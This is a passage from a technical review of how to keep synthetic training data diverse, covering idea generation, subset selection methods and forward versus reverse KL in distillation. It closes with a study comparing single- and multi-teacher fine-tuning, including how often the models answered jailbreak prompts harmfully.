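The probability filter seems to add nothing to the other two mechanisms. With all three in place, the method accepted 950 of 1,000 packaging ideas, and the reported duplicate rate of 5.0% accounts for all 50 rejections. The filter apparently removed no ideas, perhaps because the prompt had already asked for probabilities below 0.10. The stated probabilities were also a weak indicator of originality. Among ideas from plain prompting, their correlation with distance from the center of the set was −0.065.

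There is better evidence for changing the prompts, which reduced the share of exam questions rejected as duplicates from 15.5% to 8.1%. For packaging ideas, the share fell from 30.1% to 11.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% with GPT-5 mini.

#### Two traps in the evaluation

The 0% near-duplicate rates are less impressive than they look. The memory rejects any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85, and the evaluation defines near-duplicates with the same cut-off and embeddings. Any method with this memory must therefore score 0%, however repetitive its ideas are in other ways. Lingo and Chhajer repeated the test with a different embedding model and their method still scored 0%, but plain prompting scored only 0.8%, which left little room for improvement.

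Retention is also misleading because it depends on a method's starting diversity. If one method's diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and another's from 0.60 to 0.17, the first retains 33% and the second 28%, even though the second ends with more diversity. In one packaging run scored with the other embedding model, plain prompting had the highest retention of all seven methods, at 32.7%, against 28.7% for the full method. Lingo and Chhajer attribute this to its lower starting point. Averaged over three runs with the original embeddings, plain prompting had the lowest retention in the table, but it did not differ significantly from the full method. Each score also depends on just two batches of five ideas, so comparing absolute diversity over many late batches would be more reliable.

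#### Costs and effects on training

The full method costs $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates. It is slower than independent calls because each prompt depends on the results of the previous batch. It also steers the model away from obvious ideas, which is useful for inventing packaging but questionable for an introductory biology exam, which should include many of the obvious questions.

Lingo and Chhajer tested the data by training classifiers to predict each item's category. When they limited every dataset to the same number of common categories, the full method scored slightly higher than plain prompting on packaging (19.3% against 17.1%) and writing (14.2% against 13.2%), but much lower on exam questions (12.7% against 83.8%). However, they tested each classifier on held-out items from its own dataset, so repeated questions could have made the plain-prompting dataset easier to predict.

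The classifier for the full method's exam questions also had only 54 training examples, compared with 355 for plain prompting, probably because the model made up its own category names. The method rejected few questions as duplicates, accepting 919 of 1,000, but the test then discarded categories with fewer than ten items, which left only 247 questions even before the limit on categories. The packaging data had the same problem, with 707 category names for 950 ideas, so nearly every category counted as neglected under the instruction to fill gaps. A fixed list of categories, written before the pilot, would avoid both problems.

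## Selecting a varied subset of existing data

Selecting rows from a finished dataset can change how common each template is, but it can't add a template that the model never wrote. In the earlier set of 1,000 story openings, with 700 suitcase, 200 bookshop and 100 lighthouse rows, the most varied selection has equal numbers of all three templates. Adding a fourth would require new prompts. Selection also shrinks the dataset. Because only 100 rows use the lighthouse template, an even split leaves at most 300 rows.

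Real losses can be larger. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, generated data for four language tasks, including sentiment classification and grammatical parsing, and filtered out near-duplicates. To match the size of the human datasets, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data, partly because their sampling settings for two of the tasks made the output more repetitive.

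### Near-duplicate removal and cluster caps

Deleting rows that share too many word sequences takes the least compute. Comparing every pair in full is slow, so Lago and colleagues approximate Jaccard similarity with MinHash, which gives every word sequence a pseudorandom number and records the lowest number in each row. The lowest number across two rows is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, so the two rows' lowest numbers match with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. The share of matches over 100 different numberings gives a good estimate of that similarity.

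Their filter removes rows until no two have an estimated similarity above 0.4. Two suitcase openings have a similarity of 0.53, measured on three-word sequences. If the other skeletons repeat as much of their wording, a threshold of 0.4 would cut the 1,000 openings to three rows, and a threshold of 0.8 would delete almost nothing. Deduplication works well on accidental copies, but it removes too many or too few rows to rebalance a collapsed dataset.

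Thresholds on embeddings also have to be reset for each embedding model. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) compares its method with a filter that uses a cosine threshold of 0.9. That threshold comes from earlier work that used a different embedding model, so the filter may have removed far more or far fewer rows than its designers intended.

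A cap on the number of rows per cluster gives finer control. The clusters can come from skeleton counts, embeddings or a language model's labels. For the story openings, the cap has these effects:

| Cap per skeleton | Rows kept | Suitcase / bookshop / lighthouse | Effective skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 / 20 / 10% | 2.2 |
| 300 | 600 | 50 / 33 / 17% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 500 | 40 / 40 / 20% | 2.9 |
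| 100 | 300 | 33 / 33 / 33% | 3.0 |

A loose cap gives most of the benefit and keeps twice as many rows as the strictest one. If human writers use some skeletons more often than others, each skeleton's cap should be proportional to how often they use it.

Taking the same number of rows from every cluster is riskier, because some clusters may consist mostly of bad rows. In *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this method on UltraChat, a large set of model-written conversations, along with a filter that goes through the rows from best to worst and skips any too similar to one already kept. Students trained on either selection did slightly worse on average than those trained using the coverage method described next, and often much worse on the prompts that students handled worst.

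### Coverage selection

Coverage selection chooses rows that represent the whole dataset. For a dataset $V$ and a selected subset $S$, the facility location function adds up each row's similarity to its closest selected row:

$$F(S) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in S} \text{sim}(v, a)$$

The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Finding the best subset exactly is impractical for a large dataset, so a greedy algorithm builds one row at a time:

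1. Start with an empty subset.
2. For every unselected row, calculate how much adding it would raise $F$.
3. Add the row with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset reaches the desired size.

A row's gain never increases as the subset grows, because the rows already chosen may represent the same part of the dataset. As long as no similarity is negative, this property ensures that the greedy subset has at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It also saves time, because a row's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain, so the script can recalculate gains for only the most promising rows.

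Suppose we want to keep two of four items. A, B and C have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to D, and the quality scores of A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Ranking by quality keeps A and B. Their coverage is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.0, where the last two terms are the similarities of C and D to the kept items. Coverage selection starts with A, which ties with B and C at 2.9. Adding B or C would then gain 0.1, while adding D gains 0.9, so it keeps A and D, for a total of 3.8.

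Bukharin and colleagues combine the two criteria in a method called QDIT. It picks the row with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{coverage gain} + \alpha \times \text{quality}$$

With A already selected, the choice between B and D depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Score for B | Score for D | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coverage only) | 0.10 | 0.90 | D |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | D |
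| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.76 | D |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 | B |
| 1 (quality only) | 0.90 | 0.70 | B |

The switch at 0.8 is specific to this example. Coverage is a sum over all rows, so its gains grow with the size of the dataset, while quality scores don't. If each item stood for 100 identical rows, the coverage gains would be 100 times as large and the switch would come at 0.9975. Dividing coverage by the number of rows removes this dependence, but a developer should still try several weights.

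#### What coverage does for the student

Bukharin and colleagues selected between 1,000 and 10,000 rows from each of five instruction datasets, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each subset, and scored its answers with a reward model. Compared with selecting on quality alone, QDIT raised the average score by only 1.5%, but it raised the average for each model's worst tenth of answers by 5.2%. On Alpaca, a model-written dataset, the worst tenth improved from 2.31 to 2.51, while the best tenth fell from 9.07 to 8.79. Broader coverage is a plausible reason for the improvement in the worst answers, since a model trained on more kinds of request should fail badly on fewer of them.

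Values of the weight $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 usually worked best, and performance dropped significantly at 0.1, where coverage dominated. Not counting the embeddings and quality scores, selecting 10,000 rows took about nine minutes on one GPU, roughly 2% of the computation for training on them.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that favors rows unlike one another. It gives a subset $Y$ a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two rows with similarity $s$, that determinant is

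$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

In the example, the determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for A and B, and 0.99 for A and D. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) account for quality in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* by multiplying each similarity by the quality scores of both rows. This multiplies the determinant by the square of each selected row's quality score. A and D are then about three times as probable as A and B, instead of five.

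If similarity is the dot product of embeddings, the determinant is always zero for a subset with more rows than the embeddings have dimensions, so 768-dimensional embeddings would limit the subset to 768 rows. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit with a similarity that decays exponentially with squared distance, and they search for a good subset with another greedy algorithm. They consider it practical for several hundred thousand rows.

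Determinant-based selection differs from coverage selection mainly in that the determinant depends only on the selected rows, so an isolated row counts as much as one that represents a hundred others.

Wang and colleagues selected 10,000 of 50,000 rows from Alpaca and from UltraChat, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A GPT-4 judge compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

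| Selection | Alpaca win rate | UltraChat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 57% |
| Embedding deduplication | 19% | 58% |
| Determinantal, text embeddings | 20% | 58% |
| Determinantal, normalized gradients | 26% | 58% |
| Longest responses | 39% | 64% |
| Longest responses and normalized gradients | 41% | 64% |
| All 50,000 rows | 21% | 64% |

Selecting for diversity helped on Alpaca, which is more repetitive, but hardly at all on UltraChat. Even the Alpaca result is doubtful, because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. The student trained on the gradient-based selection averaged 104 tokens per answer, compared with 90 for the one trained on a random selection. The two students scored almost the same on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding (21.7 and 21.6).

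### Selecting by gradients

An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights. If two examples have nearly the same gradient, they teach the model nearly the same thing, even if their wording differs. To first order, training on one example lowers the loss on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) reason that a set with varied gradients should therefore help on a wider range of unseen problems. They calculate gradients with a small model, compress each one to 1,024 numbers by random projection, and apply the Vendi score to the results, a measure they call G-Vendi.

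To test G-Vendi, the researchers had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write 1.5 million math problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They drew 300 subsets with different amounts of variety from these pools and trained a model on each. On math benchmarks unlike the training data, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary Vendi score on embeddings. For natural language inference, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.84.

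Students trained on 10,000 varied rows often beat students trained on 100,000 less varied rows on these unfamiliar benchmarks. On test problems similar to the training data, size mattered more, and extra variety didn't reliably help once a dataset was past the lowest levels of variety. All the subsets for a task came from one pool, so differences between generators can't explain these results, which makes the experiment some of the best evidence that selecting for variety can improve a student.

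A second experiment shows how embeddings can lead to the wrong choice. Jung and colleagues generated one math dataset from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. At 10,000 rows each, the dataset with more personas had the higher embedding-based Vendi score (24.5 against 22.0). But the dataset with more seed problems had the higher G-Vendi score (63.2 against 51.9), and students trained on it scored much higher on unfamiliar benchmarks (54.8 against 38.2).

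Prismatic Synthesis applies this idea while generating data. It groups existing rows by gradient, generates new ones, keeps only those in the smaller groups, and repeats. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a million of the resulting math problems averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for a model that DeepSeek distilled from a teacher about 20 times as large. The two models differ in more than data variety, so the controlled subsets are stronger evidence.

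#### Small budgets and target tasks

Gradients can also be used to select data for a particular task. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) score each row by how closely its gradient matches those of a few target examples. They then subtract a penalty for similarity to rows already selected, a method called graph cut. They also add up to ten synthetic examples to fill gaps that no existing row could.

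Llama-2-7B scored 47.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after fine-tuning on the 0.5% of about 270,000 rows that the full method selected. It scored 45.2% when an existing method chose the rows by gradient match alone, and 45.0% with random rows. Most of the gain came from the similarity penalty, which raised accuracy from 45.9% to 47.4% in a separate test without synthetic examples. At 5% of the rows, the full method's lead over the existing one shrank to 0.9 points, probably because repetition does less harm in a larger subset.

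Facility location did worse than ranking by gradient in this setting. The target set was so small that about ten rows covered it. After that, adding any other row gave almost no gain, so the remaining choices were close to random. *SMART* (2024) found that facility location worked best for choosing rows when each task had a small budget, while graph cut or a determinant-based function worked better with larger budgets. No objective is best in general, so a developer may need to test more than one.

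Gradients also take a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues first had to fine-tune a model on a random 5% of the data, then calculate a gradient for every row at four checkpoints. When they fine-tuned on only 0.5%, their selection was worse than random.

### Selecting by internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Many features respond to a recognizable pattern, such as questions about burglary. A script can check which features a dataset activates, then select or generate rows that activate the missing ones.

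In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the method to guide generation. They start with a reference collection for the task, use a language model to identify the relevant features, and measure the share of these that the synthetic data covers. For each missing feature, they generate candidate examples and keep those that activate it strongly. On detecting toxic messages, a model trained on their data scored 62.6, compared with 58.8 for the best competing synthesis method and 49.6 for the full human-labeled dataset. On a test of following instructions, training on 2,000 of their examples gave results comparable to training on 300,000 from Magpie, an earlier method.

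Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with toxicity-detection performance. Performance also rose with coverage when Li and colleagues held the number of synthetic examples at 200, so the gain didn't come only from having more data. But some of their method's advantage may come from starting with a reference collection that shows what the task involves, whereas several competing methods work from general prompts. Li and colleagues also cite early results on math and coding as a sign that features from a single layer may miss complex reasoning.

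Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, use a sparse autoencoder purely for selection. Each additional row that activates a feature adds less to the score than the last, and better rows count for more. They also limit how many rows can come from each range of lengths, because their quality scorer favors short ones. They selected 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, with the objective tests and the judged ones weighted equally:

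| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| Hard to compress (ZIP) | 43.0 | 54.2 | 51.3 |
| Coverage and quality (QDIT) | 45.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| Topic tags and quality (MIG) | 45.3 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Features and quality (H-MSAE) | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

The advantage over random selection at 8B may be exaggerated. That random run scored 66.7 on MMLU, while all the other 8B subsets scored at least 77.5, so its low score may be due to chance. The lead over MIG is more reliable, since it averaged 0.6 to 1.6 points across three training runs at each size.

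Variety doesn't explain all these differences. The random subset was more diverse than MIG's by Cui and colleagues' measure of spread in the embeddings (156 against 149), but MIG's rows had higher quality scores and produced better student models.

The method took seven hours, nearly all of it spent embedding and scoring the full dataset. The selection itself took about half a minute. MIG took more than 36 hours, mostly because a language model had to tag every row.

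### When more variety doesn't help

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, built seven synthetic datasets of varying diversity for each of two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. For the questions, they lowered diversity by replacing some question-answer pairs with paraphrases of others. For the stories, they changed the number of topics in the prompts. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then measured loss on human-written test data.

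In the main comparison, more diverse synthetic data gave lower loss, but human data always did better. The most varied synthetic stories had more diverse wording than the human ones and still produced worse models. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the human stories. The estimated KL divergence from the human data was 2.5 to 3.0 for the synthetic stories, compared with about 0.01 for the questions. The mismatch tended to grow with diversity, but the loss still fell, so the extra variety seems to have helped without making up for the mismatch.

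More diversity hurt results in some of the tests on questions. In repeats of the experiment with different dataset sizes, the smallest model got worse as diversity rose, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined. When synthetic questions were added to about 2,200 human ones, the less diverse versions helped more, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model. The study suggests that small models struggle to fit varied data on long documents. It measured diversity with distinct-5, so it can't separate new questions from new wording.

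### Noise and errors can pass for variety

A garbled row resembles nothing else in the dataset, so many diversity measures will score it highly. Suppose 990 of 1,000 rows use three templates and the other 10 are unrelated gibberish. A near-duplicate filter strict enough to remove rows that share a template keeps one row per template and all 10 gibberish rows, which raises the share of gibberish from 1% to 77%.

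Wrong answers can cause the same problem less visibly. If most correct solutions to a problem follow the same steps while each wrong one fails differently, selecting for different solutions will favor mistakes. Coverage selection is partly protected in a large dataset, because an isolated row represents only itself and so adds less coverage than a row from a large group that is still uncovered. Methods that look for the most distant row lack this protection. One is k-center, which *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) describes as minimizing the greatest distance from any row to its nearest selected one. A single garbled row far from everything else can determine that distance.

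Noise may also explain ZIP's poor results in the Tulu 3 comparison. According to *MIG* (2025), ZIP favors subsets with low compression ratios, and random characters are among the hardest text to compress. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, selecting with unnormalized gradients favored short responses with unusually large gradients. The Alpaca student's win rate fell to 8%, less than half the rate with randomly selected rows, and its answers averaged only 34 tokens.

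Internal features need a similar check. Li and colleagues examined one feature that responded only to the word "According", and their relevance step excluded it. A method that rewarded every new feature equally would have selected examples to cover it.

The usual protection is to remove errors before selecting for variety. For their math data, Jung and colleagues generated three solutions to each problem and kept the problem only if at least two agreed on the answer. This catches random mistakes, but not ones the teacher makes consistently. Cui and colleagues found that removing the quality weighting from their method lowered the smallest model's average score from 46.8 to 45.4. Quality filters can narrow the data, as an earlier section showed, so the developer should set a minimum quality and then select for variety among the rows that pass.

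Choosing the hardest rows is a poor way to select good synthetic data. Lago and colleagues ranked rows by how a classifier learned them during training. Synthetic rows that the classifier usually labeled correctly generally made better training sets than harder ones, possibly because many of the hard rows had wrong labels.

Reading 100 rows from before selection and 100 from after will show whether the error rate has risen sharply. The most isolated rows are worth reading separately, since they are the most likely to be either rare and useful or broken.

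The selected subset also has to outperform a random one of the same size and similar average length. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many published methods did worse than random selection when they chose large training sets from pools of millions of rows. Choosing a random subset takes almost no compute, and training one small student on it can show whether the extra computation for selection was worthwhile.

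## Choosing teachers and a distillation objective

The way a student learns from its teacher also affects how much variety the student's outputs retain. A developer must choose which teachers to use, whether to train the student on only their text or also their token probabilities, which model generates the training text, and how to measure the mismatch between student and teacher.

Training on the teacher's written outputs is the simplest method, and the only one available when a company sells a model's text but not its probabilities. At each position, the student trains on only the token the teacher sampled. If the teacher uses a particular skeleton in 0.1% of its stories, a dataset of 1,000 stories has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

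A student trained to match the teacher's token probabilities gets far more information than one trained only on the teacher's text. From a single story that opens with a suitcase, it can learn that the teacher also gave some probability to the bookshop and lighthouse openings. Comparing probabilities is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, so researchers usually choose a teacher and student from the same model family.

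In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each point in it. The student then gets guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, which rarely appear in the teacher's text. On-policy distillation takes more compute because the student has to write new text throughout training, while a developer can save the teacher's text and reuse it.

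### Forward and reverse KL

For a teacher $T$ and a student $S$, the two usual ways to score the mismatch at one position are

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) = \sum_v T(v)\ln\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = \sum_v S(v)\ln\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible tokens. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that misses something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that writes things the teacher wouldn't.

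Suppose the first token decides the story's opening, and 1% of the teacher's openings are nonsense. Two small students, neither able to copy the teacher exactly, end up with different errors:

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 69% | 50% | 97% |
| Bookshop | 20% | 18% | 1% |
| Lighthouse | 10% | 12% | 1% |
| Nonsense | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | **0.20** | 0.59 |
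| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.44 | **0.28** |
| Effective number of openings | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Forward KL favors the broad student, whose outputs are more varied than the teacher's, though much of the extra variety is nonsense. Reverse KL favors the narrow student.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text also minimizes forward KL. Its cross-entropy loss equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, and training the student can reduce only the KL.

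### Why forward KL raises the student's entropy

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that a student trained to a forward-KL optimum has more entropy than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains:

$$H(S) = H(T) + \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S)$$

All three terms are averages over the positions in the training text. The proof compares the student with a slightly sharper copy of itself:

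1. The student gives each token a score $z_v$, called a logit, and a probability $e^{z_v}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Multiplying every logit by a number slightly above 1 makes the student a little more confident everywhere. At an optimum, such a small change can't alter the average loss to first order.
3. The rate at which it alters the loss is the average logit of tokens drawn from the student, minus the average logit of tokens drawn from the teacher. These two averages must therefore be equal.
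4. A token's log-probability is $z_v - \ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ is the same for every token at a position. The student's average log-probability is therefore also the same for both kinds of draw. With the sign reversed, the average over the student's own tokens is its entropy. Over the teacher's tokens it is the cross-entropy, $H(T) + \mathrm{KL}(T\|S)$.

If the teacher has an entropy of 0.50 nats per token and the student still diverges from it by 0.10 at an optimum, the student's entropy is 0.60. Its effective number of next tokens is 1.82, compared with the teacher's 1.65. The broad student in the table isn't at an optimum, because its entropy is 1.23 nats and the identity gives 0.85 + 0.20 = 1.05. Making it slightly more confident would lower its forward KL.

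The identity also predicts that a model trained on ordinary text will have entropy equal to its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. The prediction held closely on the data each model had last trained on. They conclude that language models tend to put some probability on text outside the data's range, as the broad student does with nonsense, so higher entropy alone isn't evidence of more good ideas.

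### Reverse KL matters more than who writes the text

Reverse KL has no matching identity. It splits into two terms that pull in opposite directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, T) = -\sum_v S(v)\ln T(v) \;-\; H(S)$$

The student can lower the left-hand term by concentrating probability on the teacher's most likely tokens, or lower the total by raising its own entropy. In simulations with a very small model, concentration usually had the larger effect, and the student ended with less entropy than its teacher. The student ended with more entropy than its teacher when it had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's probabilities were nearly flat. Zucchet and Linderman did not see this reversal in average entropy when they distilled real language models.

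On-policy distillation usually trains on student-written text with reverse KL, and either could lower the student's entropy. To separate the two effects, Zucchet and Linderman used math problems to distill Qwen3 teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a base model with 0.6 billion. They tried forward and reverse KL with each teacher, on both student-written and teacher-written text, for a total of 12 runs. In every case, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Switching the divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as switching who wrote the text, and student-written text gave slightly higher entropy than teacher-written text. The usual on-policy recipe therefore lowers entropy because of reverse KL. Teacher size made almost no difference.

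Zucchet and Linderman ran each combination only once, but the effect went in the same direction for all three teachers. They used only math problems and measured entropy per token, which can stay high even when outputs repeat the same templates.

Accuracy depended on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, the forward-KL students scored lower on MATH500, a set of competition problems, than the student had before distillation, probably because higher entropy makes it more likely that a long solution will include a wrong token. At temperature 0.6, all 12 students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, compared with 42.9% before distillation. A developer who compares objectives at only one temperature may choose the wrong objective.

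Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with three runs per setting. Forward KL gave average accuracies of 71–73% regardless of which model wrote the text. Reverse KL gave 35–72%, depending heavily on the learning rate. Forward KL also raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts by more than reverse KL did.

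#### When the student is its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher's answers less varied. The student learns from those answers and then becomes the next teacher, whose answers are even less varied.

Zucchet and Linderman fine-tuned Olmo 3 this way on chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. It stayed stable with a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL and a teacher that averaged the student's recent weights. They also note that one published self-distillation paper reports using reverse KL although its code uses forward KL, so it is worth checking the code before copying a recipe.

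Developers can also easily overlook how many token probabilities the comparison uses. To save memory, they often keep only the most likely tokens, then either rescale those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 or group all the others into one extra token. In the self-distillation runs, keeping fewer of the student's top tokens raised entropy when the others were grouped, but made little difference with rescaling.

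### Why fine-tuning still loses so much variety

Training on a teacher's text can leave a student with higher entropy than its teacher but less diversity than the base model it started from. Zucchet and Linderman compare the student with its teacher, while Karouzos and colleagues compare it with the base model and find that supervised fine-tuning on text from two teachers removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Olmo 3's Think line.

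Suppose the base model has 10 equally common skeletons, the teacher has two, and the student's remaining divergence from the teacher is 0.22 nats. The student's effective number of skeletons is then $2 \times e^{0.22} = 2.5$. That is 25% more than the teacher's and 75% less than the base model's.

OLMo 2's entropy, for example, fell during supervised fine-tuning, even though the objective was forward KL, because the fine-tuning data had much lower entropy than the pretraining data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the data directly by fine-tuning models on about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote less varied stories.

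Sampling settings probably widen the gap. Karouzos and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which removes much of the excess spread in a forward-KL student's distribution. A student can therefore have more entropy than its teacher at temperature 1 without writing more varied text in normal use.

Lowering the teacher's sampling temperature also makes its outputs less varied. If a single token decides the skeleton, a teacher that splits its openings 70/20/10 at temperature 1 will split them 81/14/5 at 0.7, and the effective number of openings falls from 2.2 to 1.8. A student trained on the text sampled at 0.7 has a narrower target. Zucchet and Linderman sampled their teachers at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, so that the text would reflect each teacher's full distribution. A developer building a synthetic dataset has to weigh this coverage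 against the errors a higher temperature brings.

### Keeping the teacher's uncertain tokens

Reverse KL does the most harm where the teacher gives several tokens a reasonable probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, using reverse KL on text the student generated. On problems from the AIME, a hard math competition, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8% of the student's.

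They also found that reverse KL gives an unstable training signal at such positions. In a simulation with 80 possible tokens, the student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was confident and 84 times when it was uncertain. The simulated student learned from one sampled token at a time, as many on-policy methods do, so some of the instability may come from the sampling.

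Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats:

$$\text{loss}_t = \text{reverse KL}_t + \begin{cases}\text{forward KL}_t & \text{if } H(T_t) > 0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the position in the text. The extra term applies to about 15–20% of tokens and uses only the teacher's 16 most likely next tokens, so the student doesn't have to learn the very unlikely ones. If the teacher gives "4" nearly all the probability after "2 + 2 =", the student learns to do the same. If the teacher might begin a proof in three ways, the student is penalized for dropping any of them.

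The table gives averages over six math benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem:

| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.7B | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 4B | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |

The gain was larger for repeated attempts, as one would expect if the students had kept more ways to solve a problem. But some of the benchmarks are small. The 4B student's 10-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. On the three largest benchmarks, its average gain in problems solved at least once was 3.2 points.

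Jin and colleagues found that rewarding the student for high entropy worked less well than their method. The bonus kept average entropy about as high, but left the student further from the teacher at the uncertain positions. Adding forward KL at a random 20% of positions also did worse on most tests. They didn't count distinct solution methods, so some of the preserved entropy could still come from choices between words like "so" and "therefore".

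### One teacher or several

An objective can only preserve the variety that a teacher has, because the collision theorem implies that a student that closely matches a narrow teacher must be narrow too. Adding teachers helps if they have different habits. Four teachers that each have an effective 2.2 skeletons and contribute equally to a dataset would give it an effective 8.9 if they shared none, but still 2.2 if they all had the same habits. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so counting skeletons in a pooled pilot is worthwhile before paying for four sources.

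Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared training data written by one model with data written by four. They took about 13,500 questions from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers, and had models of three sizes answer them. A Llama 3.1 model wrote every answer in the single-source datasets, while in the others four models from different families each answered a quarter of the questions. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each of these datasets and on the human answers, and an 8-billion-parameter one on only the human answers and the two datasets from small models.

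The main result concerns perplexity on held-out human answers, where lower values mean the model predicts human text better. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 8.33. Training on a single source raised this to 11.04, while four sources lowered it to 6.88 and human answers lowered it to 4.34. The next table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model, including how often it gave a seriously harmful answer to requests wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals):

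| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity on human text | Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 14% |
| One small source | 6.88 | 64% |
| Four small sources | 5.11 | 40% |
| One medium source | 5.86 | 22% |
| Four medium sources | 4.42 | 29% |
| One large source | 5.71 | 30% |
| Four large sources | 4.86 | 51% |
| Human answers | 3.68 | 48% |

At every size, training on four sources gave lower perplexity than training on one, but the number of sources may not be the cause. The single source was always a Llama model, and for the 8-billion-parameter student it was that model's own original version. Training a model on its own output may do harm that training it on an unrelated teacher's output would not. A fairer test would also include single-source datasets from each of the other models.

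A model with lower perplexity on human text does not necessarily write more varied answers. In samples of 100 answers, the 70-billion-parameter students trained on four sources repeated less wording between answers than those trained on one, but the 8-billion-parameter student trained on four sources repeated slightly more. Embedding-based diversity did not differ significantly at either size.

#### Effects on safety

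Every fine-tuned version of the two models was more likely than the original to answer jailbreak prompts harmfully. The 70-billion-parameter model was safer with four sources than with one when the sources were small, but less safe when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest, but didn't test, that large models from different companies refuse in different ways, and that mixing their answers gives the student conflicting signals. The results also depend on an automated judge, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

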